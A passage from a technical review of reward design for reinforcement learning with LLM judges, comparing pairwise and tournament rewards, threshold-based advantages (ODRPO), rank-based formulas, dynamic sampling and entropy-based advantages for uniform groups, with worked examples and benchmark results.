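This difference mattered more because the two models that graded the finished policies also assessed the reasoning. ArenaRL's policy had been trained on reasoning that the baseline's judge never saw. One grader, Qwen3-Max, had also been the judge in training. The gain therefore can't be credited to ranking alone. On writing tasks, which involve no tools, ArenaRL's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 6.7 points.

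*Tournament-GRPO* offers a fairer comparison because its runs differed only in how they turned the judge's assessments into rewards. In every run, Qwen2.5 7B wrote eight research reports per prompt, and Qwen2.5 72B judged them against the same prompt-specific checklist. The table gives scores out of 100 on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports.

| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
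|---|---|---|
| One overall rating from 0 to 10 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Checklist-style ratings, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Checklist-style ratings with GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten versions | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best version | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The policy trained on one overall rating got worse between the two checkpoints, while the policy trained on win rates improved and finished 18 points ahead. But GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each criterion's rewards separately, did as well as comparing all pairs of responses by the second checkpoint, so comparing responses wasn't the only way to get a useful signal.

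Whether tournaments beat comparing all pairs is less clear. *Tournament-GRPO* reports a lead of 4.52 points, but that is the gap between the best of ten tournament versions and a single all-pairs run. The average version led by only about one point. Results also varied with the number of repeats, in no consistent direction. After 600 steps, a knockout scored 52.3 with three repeats and 46.3 with four, but after 1,100 steps the same versions scored 47.8 and 55.0. Each result comes from one training run, so much of this variation may be due to chance.

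The advantage over a single rating remained when Qwen3 30B, which wasn't the judge used for training, graded the policies from step 600. The policy trained on overall ratings scored 30.5, the one trained on all pairs scored 35.3, and those trained with four-response matches scored 38.8 to 42.7. The gaps were much smaller on a set of professional health questions, where overall ratings led to a score of 50.4, all pairs to 51.7, and two-response knockouts to 51.1 to 52.5.

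### Choosing an opponent

Comparisons can also produce ties if the opponent is badly chosen. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed attempts to reward research reports before the team found a method that worked. The first was checklist-style grading, with each criterion worth 0, 0.5 or 1. About half of the total scores were close to the maximum, so good and poor reports were hard to separate. Xie and colleagues suspect the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare the reports with.

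They then had a stronger model write a reference report for each prompt, and asked the judge whether the policy's report won, tied or lost. Nearly every report lost, so the rewards fell towards zero. If each report loses 95% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight will contain only losses. ArenaRL's anchor avoids this problem because it comes from the policy itself, so other responses should beat it fairly often.

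In the final version of *QUEST*, the judge sees both reports and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The program combines these into totals between 0 and 1 and calculates

score = J(policy) / (J(policy) + J(reference))

where J is a report's total. A policy report with a total of 0.72 against a reference of 0.80 gets 0.474, so it can earn partial credit without winning.

Xie and colleagues then sort the scores into five reward levels so that small fluctuations don't matter. A score of at least 0.5 gets a reward of 1, scores in the three bands below it get 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and anything under 0.425 gets 0. This brings some ties back. Against the same reference, a report with a total of 0.66 scores 0.452, in the same band as 0.474, so both get a reward of 0.5.

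A separate check on citations can break these ties. The final reward is

R = s × (0.75 + 0.25f)

where s is the reward level and f is the share of checked citations that support their claims. If two reports are at level 0.5 and have 90% and 60% of their citations supported, they earn 0.488 and 0.450. Unlike a length rule, this favours a quality the developer wants. But it can't separate reports at level 0, which all earn nothing. Xie and colleagues abandoned the first two scoring methods during early experiments, so their final results don't measure how much side-by-side scoring improved the policy.

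### Order bias and circular preferences

Judges sometimes favour a response because it comes first or second in the prompt. ArenaRL runs both orders and adds the scores, which doubles the number of comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* shuffles the responses instead. Yu proves that when the order is unrelated to the policy's choices, order bias adds variance but doesn't change the expected update. The direction of the expected update also stays the same when errors occur mainly between nearly equal outcomes.

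Yu's training runs on the simulated lunar lander fit the proof. With correct comparisons, the policy reached an average return of 262. It reached 250 with strong order bias and 258 with errors concentrated near ties, but only 70 when about the same share of comparisons were wrong regardless of how clear the difference was. These errors were artificial, and controlling a lander is much simpler than writing, so the exact figures may not carry over.

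Another objection is that a judge's preferences can be circular. It may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happened when a judge compared answers from three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the rate was 4.0% when all three models clearly differed in strength and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 21–23% throughout. Coin flips would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were only slightly more consistent than chance.

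Both judges are old. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to order bias, even though they ran every comparison in both orders. Responses from a single policy may be more alike than those from three similar models, so the rate of circles in GRPO groups could be higher than 8.5%.

Circular preferences cause more trouble in a knockout than in a comparison of all pairs, because the winner of a knockout can depend on which responses are paired. If the judge compares all pairs, each of three responses in a circle wins one of its two comparisons with the others, so the circle gives none of them an advantage. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks competitors in the same order as their win rates, so a training program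 can use the win rates instead.

An example in *Tournament-GRPO* suggests how unstable a knockout can be. After two tournaments among eight reports, the highest total was three points. Winning one tournament earns three points, so the tournaments must have had different winners, and each winner must have lost its first match in the other tournament. A judge with one consistent ranking would have picked the same winner twice. The judge used greedy decoding, so the likely reason for the different winners is that its preferences were circular or that the order of the reports in the prompt affected its choices.

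### Cost and Landesberg's fixed-budget test

Counting calls underestimates the computation that comparisons need, because each prompt contains at least two responses. If the judge compares all pairs of eight responses in both orders, it reads each response 14 times. In *Tournament-GRPO*, training took an average of 11.5 hours with the pointwise methods, 88.6 with all pairs and 59.7 with a single knockout. The knockout needed only seven calls per group, and repeating it twice more raised the time to only 67.8 hours, so most of its extra time over the pointwise methods came from something other than the number of calls. Knockout rounds have to run one after another, which may be part of the reason.

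Landesberg tested whether the extra computation improves best-of-N selection. Two judges each chose among four responses by scoring them separately, comparing all six pairs, or comparing only four pairs.

| Judge | Method | Tokens used | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | Separate scores | 199,087 | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | All six pairs | 478,549 | 12.3% |
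| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | Four pairs | Reported as equal to separate scores | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Separate scores | 180,389 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | All six pairs | 370,950 | 68.6% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Four pairs | Reported as equal to separate scores | 73.2% |

Full comparison did worse than separate scores for both judges, despite using more than twice as many tokens. The four-pair version also did worse. It seems to match separate scores in number of calls, not in token budget as Landesberg describes, because at the same number of tokens per comparison, GPT-4.1-mini would have needed about 319,000 tokens for four pairs.

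This test gives strong reason not to assume that comparisons are always better, but it has several weaknesses. The samples are small, and both judges did better with four pairs than with six, which suggests that the results are imprecise. The judge saw each pair only once, so the test did not correct for order bias. GPT-5 also probably produced the reference scores by scoring each response separately. If so, the test favours separate scores, especially when GPT-5 is the judge, because it would be partly reproducing its own earlier ratings.

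On 3,741 prompts from the main benchmark, however, Landesberg found that comparisons worked better than separate scores. Counting wins in the available comparisons achieved 51.3% of the possible improvement, while separate scores achieved 20.7%, but the comparisons may have come from a stronger model than the scores. Yu's test avoids this problem because the same model produced both, and the simulator supplied the true outcomes. In that test, comparisons were eight to ten percentage points more accurate than scores.

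### Forced differences between equal responses

A judge that must choose a winner will choose one even when two responses are equally good. Rank-based rewards then give those responses different advantages, and a group of eight equally good responses gets advantages as large as those in a group with real differences. Pointwise ratings would sometimes have given all eight the same score and produced no update, which is the right result.

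If the choices are random, they cancel out over many groups. But if they reflect a consistent preference for something irrelevant, such as length, they have the same effect as a length rule. Letting the judge declare a tie may help, but in Landesberg's comparisons the judge had that option and still chose a side in 96% of pairs. A developer can also count a pair as tied when the judge changes its choice after the order is reversed. If the judge is only guessing, this will catch about half of the false differences.

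Even random errors can prevent learning when most comparisons are between similar outcomes. In another of Yu's experiments, a policy had to land on the left half of the pad, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ranked descriptions of its attempts. At first, the descriptions left out speed and leg contact, and the policies from all five training runs crashed in every episode. After Yu added that information, 99% of attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27% of all attempts landed. Policies trained on error-free comparisons landed 92% of the time.

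Early in training, nearly all attempts ended in crashes, and the judge ordered pairs of similar crashes correctly only 53% of the time. Yu's proof guarantees that such errors don't reverse the expected update, but the useful part of the signal can still be too weak to learn from.

### Comparing only the tied responses

A developer could keep the pointwise ratings and use comparisons only to separate tied responses. In the opening case, six responses share a rating of 8 and form 15 pairs. Comparing each pair in both orders takes 30 calls, so the total is 38 including the eight rating calls. Comparing all pairs among the eight responses would take 56. Ranking the six tied responses in one prompt would reduce the total to nine. Best-of-N selection needs even fewer calls because only ties for first place matter.

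The program can then adjust the tied ratings by less than half a point, so that they all stay between the 7 and the 9. For example, it could spread the six 8s evenly from 7.6 to 8.4. Their advantages would range from −0.72 to +0.72, while the 9 and the 7 would get +1.81 and −1.81. The comparisons would influence the update less than the original ratings do.

This safeguard fails when every response in a group gets the same rating. If all eight responses are rated 8 and the program spreads them from 7.6 to 8.4, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. The comparisons then determine the entire update, however small the adjustment. A developer could skip these groups or leave out the division, but skipping them would discard the real differences that the ratings missed.

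Comparing only tied responses also leaves in place the pairs that the judge scored in the wrong order, which were about a third of the pairs with different scores in Landesberg's main benchmark. Comparing every pair could correct some of those errors but could also introduce new ones.

Landesberg ran a related test for selection, using repeated ratings instead of comparisons. The program rated each of four responses once, then rated the top two again only if their scores were close. This raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt. Rating every response five times took 20 calls and reached 51.4%. Making extra calls only in close cases gave most of that gain, although the 48.4% figure is doubtful for the reasons given earlier.

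*ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* replaced pointwise ratings entirely, so their training runs don't show how much a policy would gain if comparisons were used only to break ties. Testing this would require three runs with the same judge and information: one with the original ratings, one with comparisons added for ties, and one with comparisons for every pair. A fourth run that broke ties at random would show whether any gain came from the judge's comparisons or from having fewer ties.

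## Changing how advantages are computed from coarse scores

A developer can also leave the judge's scores as they are and change the formula that turns them into advantages, which takes no extra judge calls. If the scores are the formula's only input, it can't distinguish between two responses that both scored 8, but it can limit the damage from a bad rating or shift training effort towards certain responses and prompts.

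### Splitting a score into thresholds

ODRPO, which Patel and colleagues designed for noisy judges, replaces a rating from 1 to 10 with ten pass/fail results. A response passes threshold k if its score is at least k, so an 8 passes the first eight thresholds and fails the last two. For each threshold, the program applies the GRPO formula to the passes and fails in the group:

A_i(k) = (x_i(k) − μ_k) / √(μ_k(1 − μ_k))

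Here x_i(k) is 1 if response i passes and 0 if it fails, and μ_k is the share of the group that passes. The program multiplies each result by a weight, w_k, and adds up the ten products to get the response's advantage. A threshold contributes nothing if every response passes it or none does.

Take a group of four responses with scores of 3, 7, 8 and 8, and set every weight to 1.

| Threshold | Share that passes | Score of 3 | Score of 7 | Each score of 8 |
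|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6 and 7, each | 75% | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 8 | 50% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 9 and 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | −7.93 | +1.31 | +3.31 |

GRPO gives these responses advantages of −1.70, +0.24, +0.73 and +0.73. Dividing the sums by their standard deviation gives −1.71, +0.28, +0.71 and +0.71, so splitting the score changes almost nothing within this group. The effect of splitting depends heavily on the weights, but the two 8s stay tied under any weights because they pass the same thresholds.

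Patel and colleagues tested two sets of weights. Their Gini weights are

w_k = √k · (0.1 + 4μ_k(1 − μ_k))

The part in brackets is largest when half the group passes, and √k gives higher thresholds more weight. For thresholds below the group's median score M, the Gini-median weights also shrink the term 4μ_k(1 − μ_k) by multiplying it by e^(−(M − k)/2). The table shows the advantages for the same four scores after rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, with the median taken as 7.5.

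| Formula | Score of 3 | Score of 7 | Each score of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.70 | +0.24 | +0.73 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | −1.71 | +0.28 | +0.71 |
| ODRPO, Gini weights | −1.68 | +0.15 | +0.76 |
| ODRPO, Gini-median weights | −1.59 | −0.12 | +0.85 |

With Gini-median weights, training slightly discourages the response that scored 7 instead of slightly encouraging it. The weights shift emphasis towards the boundary between 7 and 8 but add no information about quality. If a judge gives only 7s, 8s and 9s, there are two active thresholds to weight. In the opening case (one 9, six 8s and one 7), equal weights reproduce GRPO's advantages exactly after rescaling, and Gini weights barely change them.

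### How far the thresholds contain noise

ODRPO differs more from GRPO in how it scales advantages across groups. Patel and colleagues rescaled the summed advantages over the whole batch, so groups with widely spread scores kept larger advantages. In the earlier example of seven 8s and one lower score, GRPO gives the low response an advantage of −2.65 whether it scores 7 or 3. A 7 fails one threshold that the others pass, while a 3 fails five, so ODRPO with equal weights gives the 7 an advantage of −2.65 and the 3 an advantage of −13.23 before rescaling. A one-point drop due to chance therefore has less effect relative to a real failure. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation has the same effect.

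The thresholds also limit how much a stray rating affects the other responses in the group. Suppose eight responses score 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, but the judge mistakenly gives one of the 8s a 1. Under GRPO, the mistake increases the standard deviation, and the difference in advantage between a 9 and a 7 falls from 2.83 to 0.83. Under ODRPO with equal weights, the difference falls only from 4.62 to 4.37, because the mistake changes one response's result at threshold 8 and none at threshold 9.

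With equal weights, the response that wrongly got the 1 still receives a penalty about four times the difference between a 9 and a 7, compared with three times under GRPO. Gini-median weights reduce the penalty to about the size of that difference, but they also reduce it when a response deserves a 1. So ODRPO limits the effect of some of the noise in the scores, but it can't identify which scores are wrong.

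Patel and colleagues also prove that GRPO's updates for scores with several levels don't, in general, follow the gradient of any single objective. With equal weights and large groups, ODRPO's updates follow the gradient of the sum of arcsin(√P_k) over the thresholds, where P_k is the probability that a response scores at least k. They acknowledge that the median term and the batch-wide rescaling both break this guarantee. All of the ODRPO training runs used the rescaling, so the proof doesn't explain their results.

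### What ODRPO gained in training

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B for one pass through UltraFeedback, a broad collection of prompts, with Qwen3 30B as the judge. They tested the policies on three benchmarks. FACTS measures whether answers stick to a supplied document, AlpacaEval here gives the length-adjusted win rate against the untrained policy, and IFEval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions.

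| Formula | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.0% | 56.9% | 64.8% | 46.9% |
| ODRPO, equal weights | 19.3% | 59.3% | 64.7% | 47.8% |
| ODRPO, Gini weights | 20.1% | 57.1% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| ODRPO, Gini-median weights | 20.0% | 58.1% | 66.1% | 48.1% |

The best version improved the average by 1.2 points. Equal weights achieved three-quarters of that gain and did better than Gini weights, so the choice of weights doesn't seem to be the main cause. Treating wide and narrow groups differently may matter more, but the experiment didn't test the batch-wide rescaling separately. Chance could also explain much of the difference. With 805 AlpacaEval prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, not counting variation between training runs. The reward also crashed during the GRPO run, as described earlier, which may have lowered its scores.

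The paper's headline gain of 14.8% is a relative improvement on FACTS over MaxRL, the formula that divides by the group's mean reward. Applying MaxRL's division to each threshold, with Gini-median weights, raised the score from 14.2% to 16.3%, which is below plain GRPO's 19.0%. The other headline gain, 7.5% on AlpacaEval, is also relative to MaxRL. The win rate rose from 53.2% to 57.2%, about the same as GRPO's. For a second policy, Qwen3 4B, Gini-median weights raised the average from 44.2% to 44.9% with GRPO's division and from 43.8% to 45.2% with MaxRL's.

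The gains are small but add almost no training time, since a step took about 30 seconds with either GRPO or ODRPO. Repeated ratings still improved the AlpacaEval win rate. With MaxRL's division and Gini-median weights, it rose from 57.2% with one rating per response to 59.8% when the reward was the most common of 32 ratings. This suggests that the thresholds did not remove all of the judge's noise.

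### Using only the order of the scores

A rank-based formula goes further and discards the distances between scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that this suits reward models trained on pairwise preferences, because such models learn which response is better more reliably than by how much. Their formula is

A_i = 2 − 4(ρ_i − 1)/(G − 1)

where ρ_i is the response's rank, with 1 for the best, and G is the group size. In a group of eight, the advantages run from +2 to −2 in steps of 0.57. As with ArenaRL's ranks, score compression can't affect these numbers, but the last response gets the same penalty however bad it is. An extreme score also can't shrink the differences between the others.

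Discarding distances adds no information. It removes errors in the size of a difference but not errors in the order.

The formula needs a rule for equal scores, but GOPO doesn't state one. Ranking tied responses in arbitrary order adds the same kind of noise as the random tie-breaking described earlier. If tied responses get their average rank instead, the advantages in the opening case are the same as in GRPO, and a group whose scores are all equal produces no update.

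*Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a paper on training models that reason about images and text, handles ties explicitly. Its judge reads all the correct answers to a prompt together and sorts them into tiers, treating answers in the same tier as tied. If A comes first, B and C tie, and D comes last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all the answers tie, subtracting the mean makes every score zero.

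GOPO's experiments avoided most of this problem because their rewards came from trained reward models, Skywork and QRM, rather than a prompted judge. These models output continuous scores, so different responses should rarely tie exactly. GPT-5 judged the policies during training and at the end, but its judgments were not used as rewards.

Choi, Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared each GOPO policy with the GRPO policy from the same point in training. At the end of training, GOPO won about 54% of comparisons, averaged over the three models, two tasks and three sampling temperatures. At some earlier points, its win rate was as low as 46%.

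GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and its policies at that point won 50–53% of comparisons with the final GRPO policies. Part of this speed may come from larger updates, since GOPO's squared advantages average 1.71 in a group of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO. The paper derives this increase and links it to faster drift from the starting model. A fairer test would also rescale GOPO's advantages to the same average size as GRPO's.

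### Ranks with and without new information

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, propose a similar method called RLRR. For open-ended tasks, the reward is

s_i = (r_max − r_i)/(r_max − 1)

where r_i is the response's rank and r_max is the largest rank in the group. With eight distinct ranks, this gives the same evenly spaced rewards as ArenaRL's tournaments, but here the ranks can come from sorting separate scores. The definition allows shared ranks, though the paper gives no rule for equal scores. If the opening case's scores get ranks 1, 2 and 3, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and GRPO again computes advantages of +2, 0 and −2. If all eight responses share rank 1, the formula divides zero by zero, so the program needs a special case for uniform groups.

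RLRR's rewards also came from trained reward models. In the writing experiment, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B with Skywork and URM, which score responses one at a time, and with their own ranking model, which reads four responses together and outputs their order. The table gives scores on WritingBench, where a separate critic model grades the writing.

| Source of the reward | Scores used directly | Scores converted to ranks |
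|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| URM 8B | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Ranking model | Not applicable | 81.3 |

Converting existing scores to ranks gained 0.8 and 1.6 points, much less than using the ranking model to produce the ranks. The ranking model scored 6.6 points more than the better of the converted runs, but it had different training data, so reading responses together may not explain the whole gap.

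For maths and logic, RLRR adds a small bonus for rank to the correctness reward:

s_i = c_i + 0.1 · tanh(r_max/r_i − 1)

where c_i is the reward for a correct or incorrect answer. The tanh function keeps the bonus below 0.1, so it can't outweigh correctness. When every answer is correct, the bonus still separates them. This could make training discourage correct answers that happen to rank low, so Niu and colleagues limit the negative advantage of any correct answer to −0.001.

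This version does add information, because the ranking model distinguishes between answers that the correctness check scores the same. Across eight maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.4%, compared with 53.4% under GRPO, and an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9%, compared with 62.9%. The ranks also favoured shorter correct answers, so length helped break ties alongside the reward model's assessment of quality.

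### Dropping uniform groups

When all the scores in a group are equal, none of these formulas can favour one answer over another. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularised discarding such groups. Its training program samples sixteen answers to each maths problem, removes the problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more problems until the batch is full. This step, called dynamic sampling, keeps the number of groups with unequal scores constant as the policy improves.

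DAPO adds five changes to GRPO one at a time and reports the score of Qwen2.5 32B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after each. Dynamic sampling was added last and raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest increase of the five. In a comparison on a baseline setup, training with dynamic sampling also reached the same performance sooner despite the extra sampling, but neither test used a language-model judge.

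Dynamic sampling replaces uniform groups with new ones, so the extra computation depends on how many groups are uniform. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times more answers per batch. If a judge supplies the scores, it must also rate every response before the program can determine whether to discard the group. If 16.8% of groups are uniform, as in the earlier example with eight responses, filling a batch takes 1.2 times as many responses and ratings as it would with no uniform groups. If 66.3% are uniform, it takes three times as many.

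Discarding groups also changes which prompts the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, because the policy usually gets all answers right on easy problems and all wrong on hard ones. Its method instead samples more answers to hard problems. With a judge, the discarded prompts may be those where it gives almost every response an 8, even if the responses differ greatly in quality. The policy then learns mostly from prompts that produce varied ratings, including those on which the judge is just inconsistent. Dynamic sampling can't distinguish these from prompts whose responses really differ in quality, so it fills the batch with both.

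Another objection, from *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), is that on hard problems dynamic sampling increases the average penalty for wrong answers much more than the average reward for right ones. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers. About 70% of wrong answers fall in groups with no right answer, where their advantage is zero. Dynamic sampling discards those groups, which makes the average penalty for the remaining wrong answers about 3.3 times as large and leaves right answers almost unaffected. The paper concludes that training then concentrates on avoiding wrong answers instead of reinforcing rare right ones. But discarding these groups doesn't change the advantages in the remaining groups, where positive and negative advantages still balance.

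### Learning from uniform groups with token entropy

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, keep uniform groups and give them nonzero advantages. Their method, RL-ZVP, was built for tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. If every answer in a group is right, training makes them all more likely, and if every answer is wrong, it makes them all less likely. The size of the push varies from token to token according to the policy's entropy, which measures how uncertain it was about the next token:

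H_t = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where v runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens. The advantages are

all right: A_t = α · H_t

all wrong: A_t = −α · (H_max − H_t)

where H_max is the highest entropy in the response and α is a scaling factor, usually 0.1. Suppose three tokens in a response have entropies of 0.1, 0.7 and 2. If the group is all right, they get advantages of +0.01, +0.07 and +0.20. If it is all wrong, they get −0.19, −0.13 and 0. Le and colleagues want to reinforce the uncertain tokens, where reasoning often branches, and to avoid penalising them heavily when an attempt fails.

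RL-ZVP was compared with GRPO by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Between about 30% and 99% of the groups in each batch were uniform. RL-ZVP's average accuracy over six benchmarks was 2.8 points higher than GRPO's for the smaller model and 5.2 points higher for the larger one. It also beat dynamic sampling on most benchmarks, even when dynamic sampling was allowed to generate three to five times as many answers.

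The method's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. The smaller model averaged 49.9% across three benchmarks with α at 0.1, 46.8% at 0.05 and 45.8% at 0.3, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. Replacing entropy with a fixed advantage of +1 or −1 gave 46.9%. About 70% of the gain at the best setting came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) later found much smaller gains when it added RL-ZVP to a GRPO setup that also reused earlier prompts. Scores on text, image and video tasks rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points for two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. This makes a large general benefit less likely, but it doesn't refute the original study's results, because the models and training setup were different.

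Applying RL-ZVP to a group of responses that all scored 8 requires an assumption about how good an 8 is. A correct maths answer is good whatever the other answers are, but a response that a generous judge rates 8 may be ordinary or even poor. RL-ZVP's rule treats any reward above zero as a success, so if applied literally to a 1–10 scale, it would reinforce every group with identical scores, including a group of eight responses all rated 1.

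A developer could choose a cutoff, such as 7, and reinforce groups whose responses all received the same score above it. This assumes that a given score means the same quality on every prompt. A consistently generous judge, which is harmless in GRPO, would then make the program reinforce mediocre responses.

Entropy also would not show which of the eight responses is best. It measures the policy's uncertainty about its next token, so a response with more uncertain tokens gets a larger push regardless of its quality. If the judge would give an 8 to anything the policy is likely to write, the pushes should largely cancel out over many samples, because the entropy at each position is fixed before the policy picks a token and so doesn't favour any particular choice. The signal is useful only if some of the policy's other responses would have scored lower. Le and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong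 rewards and list graded or ambiguous feedback as an open problem.
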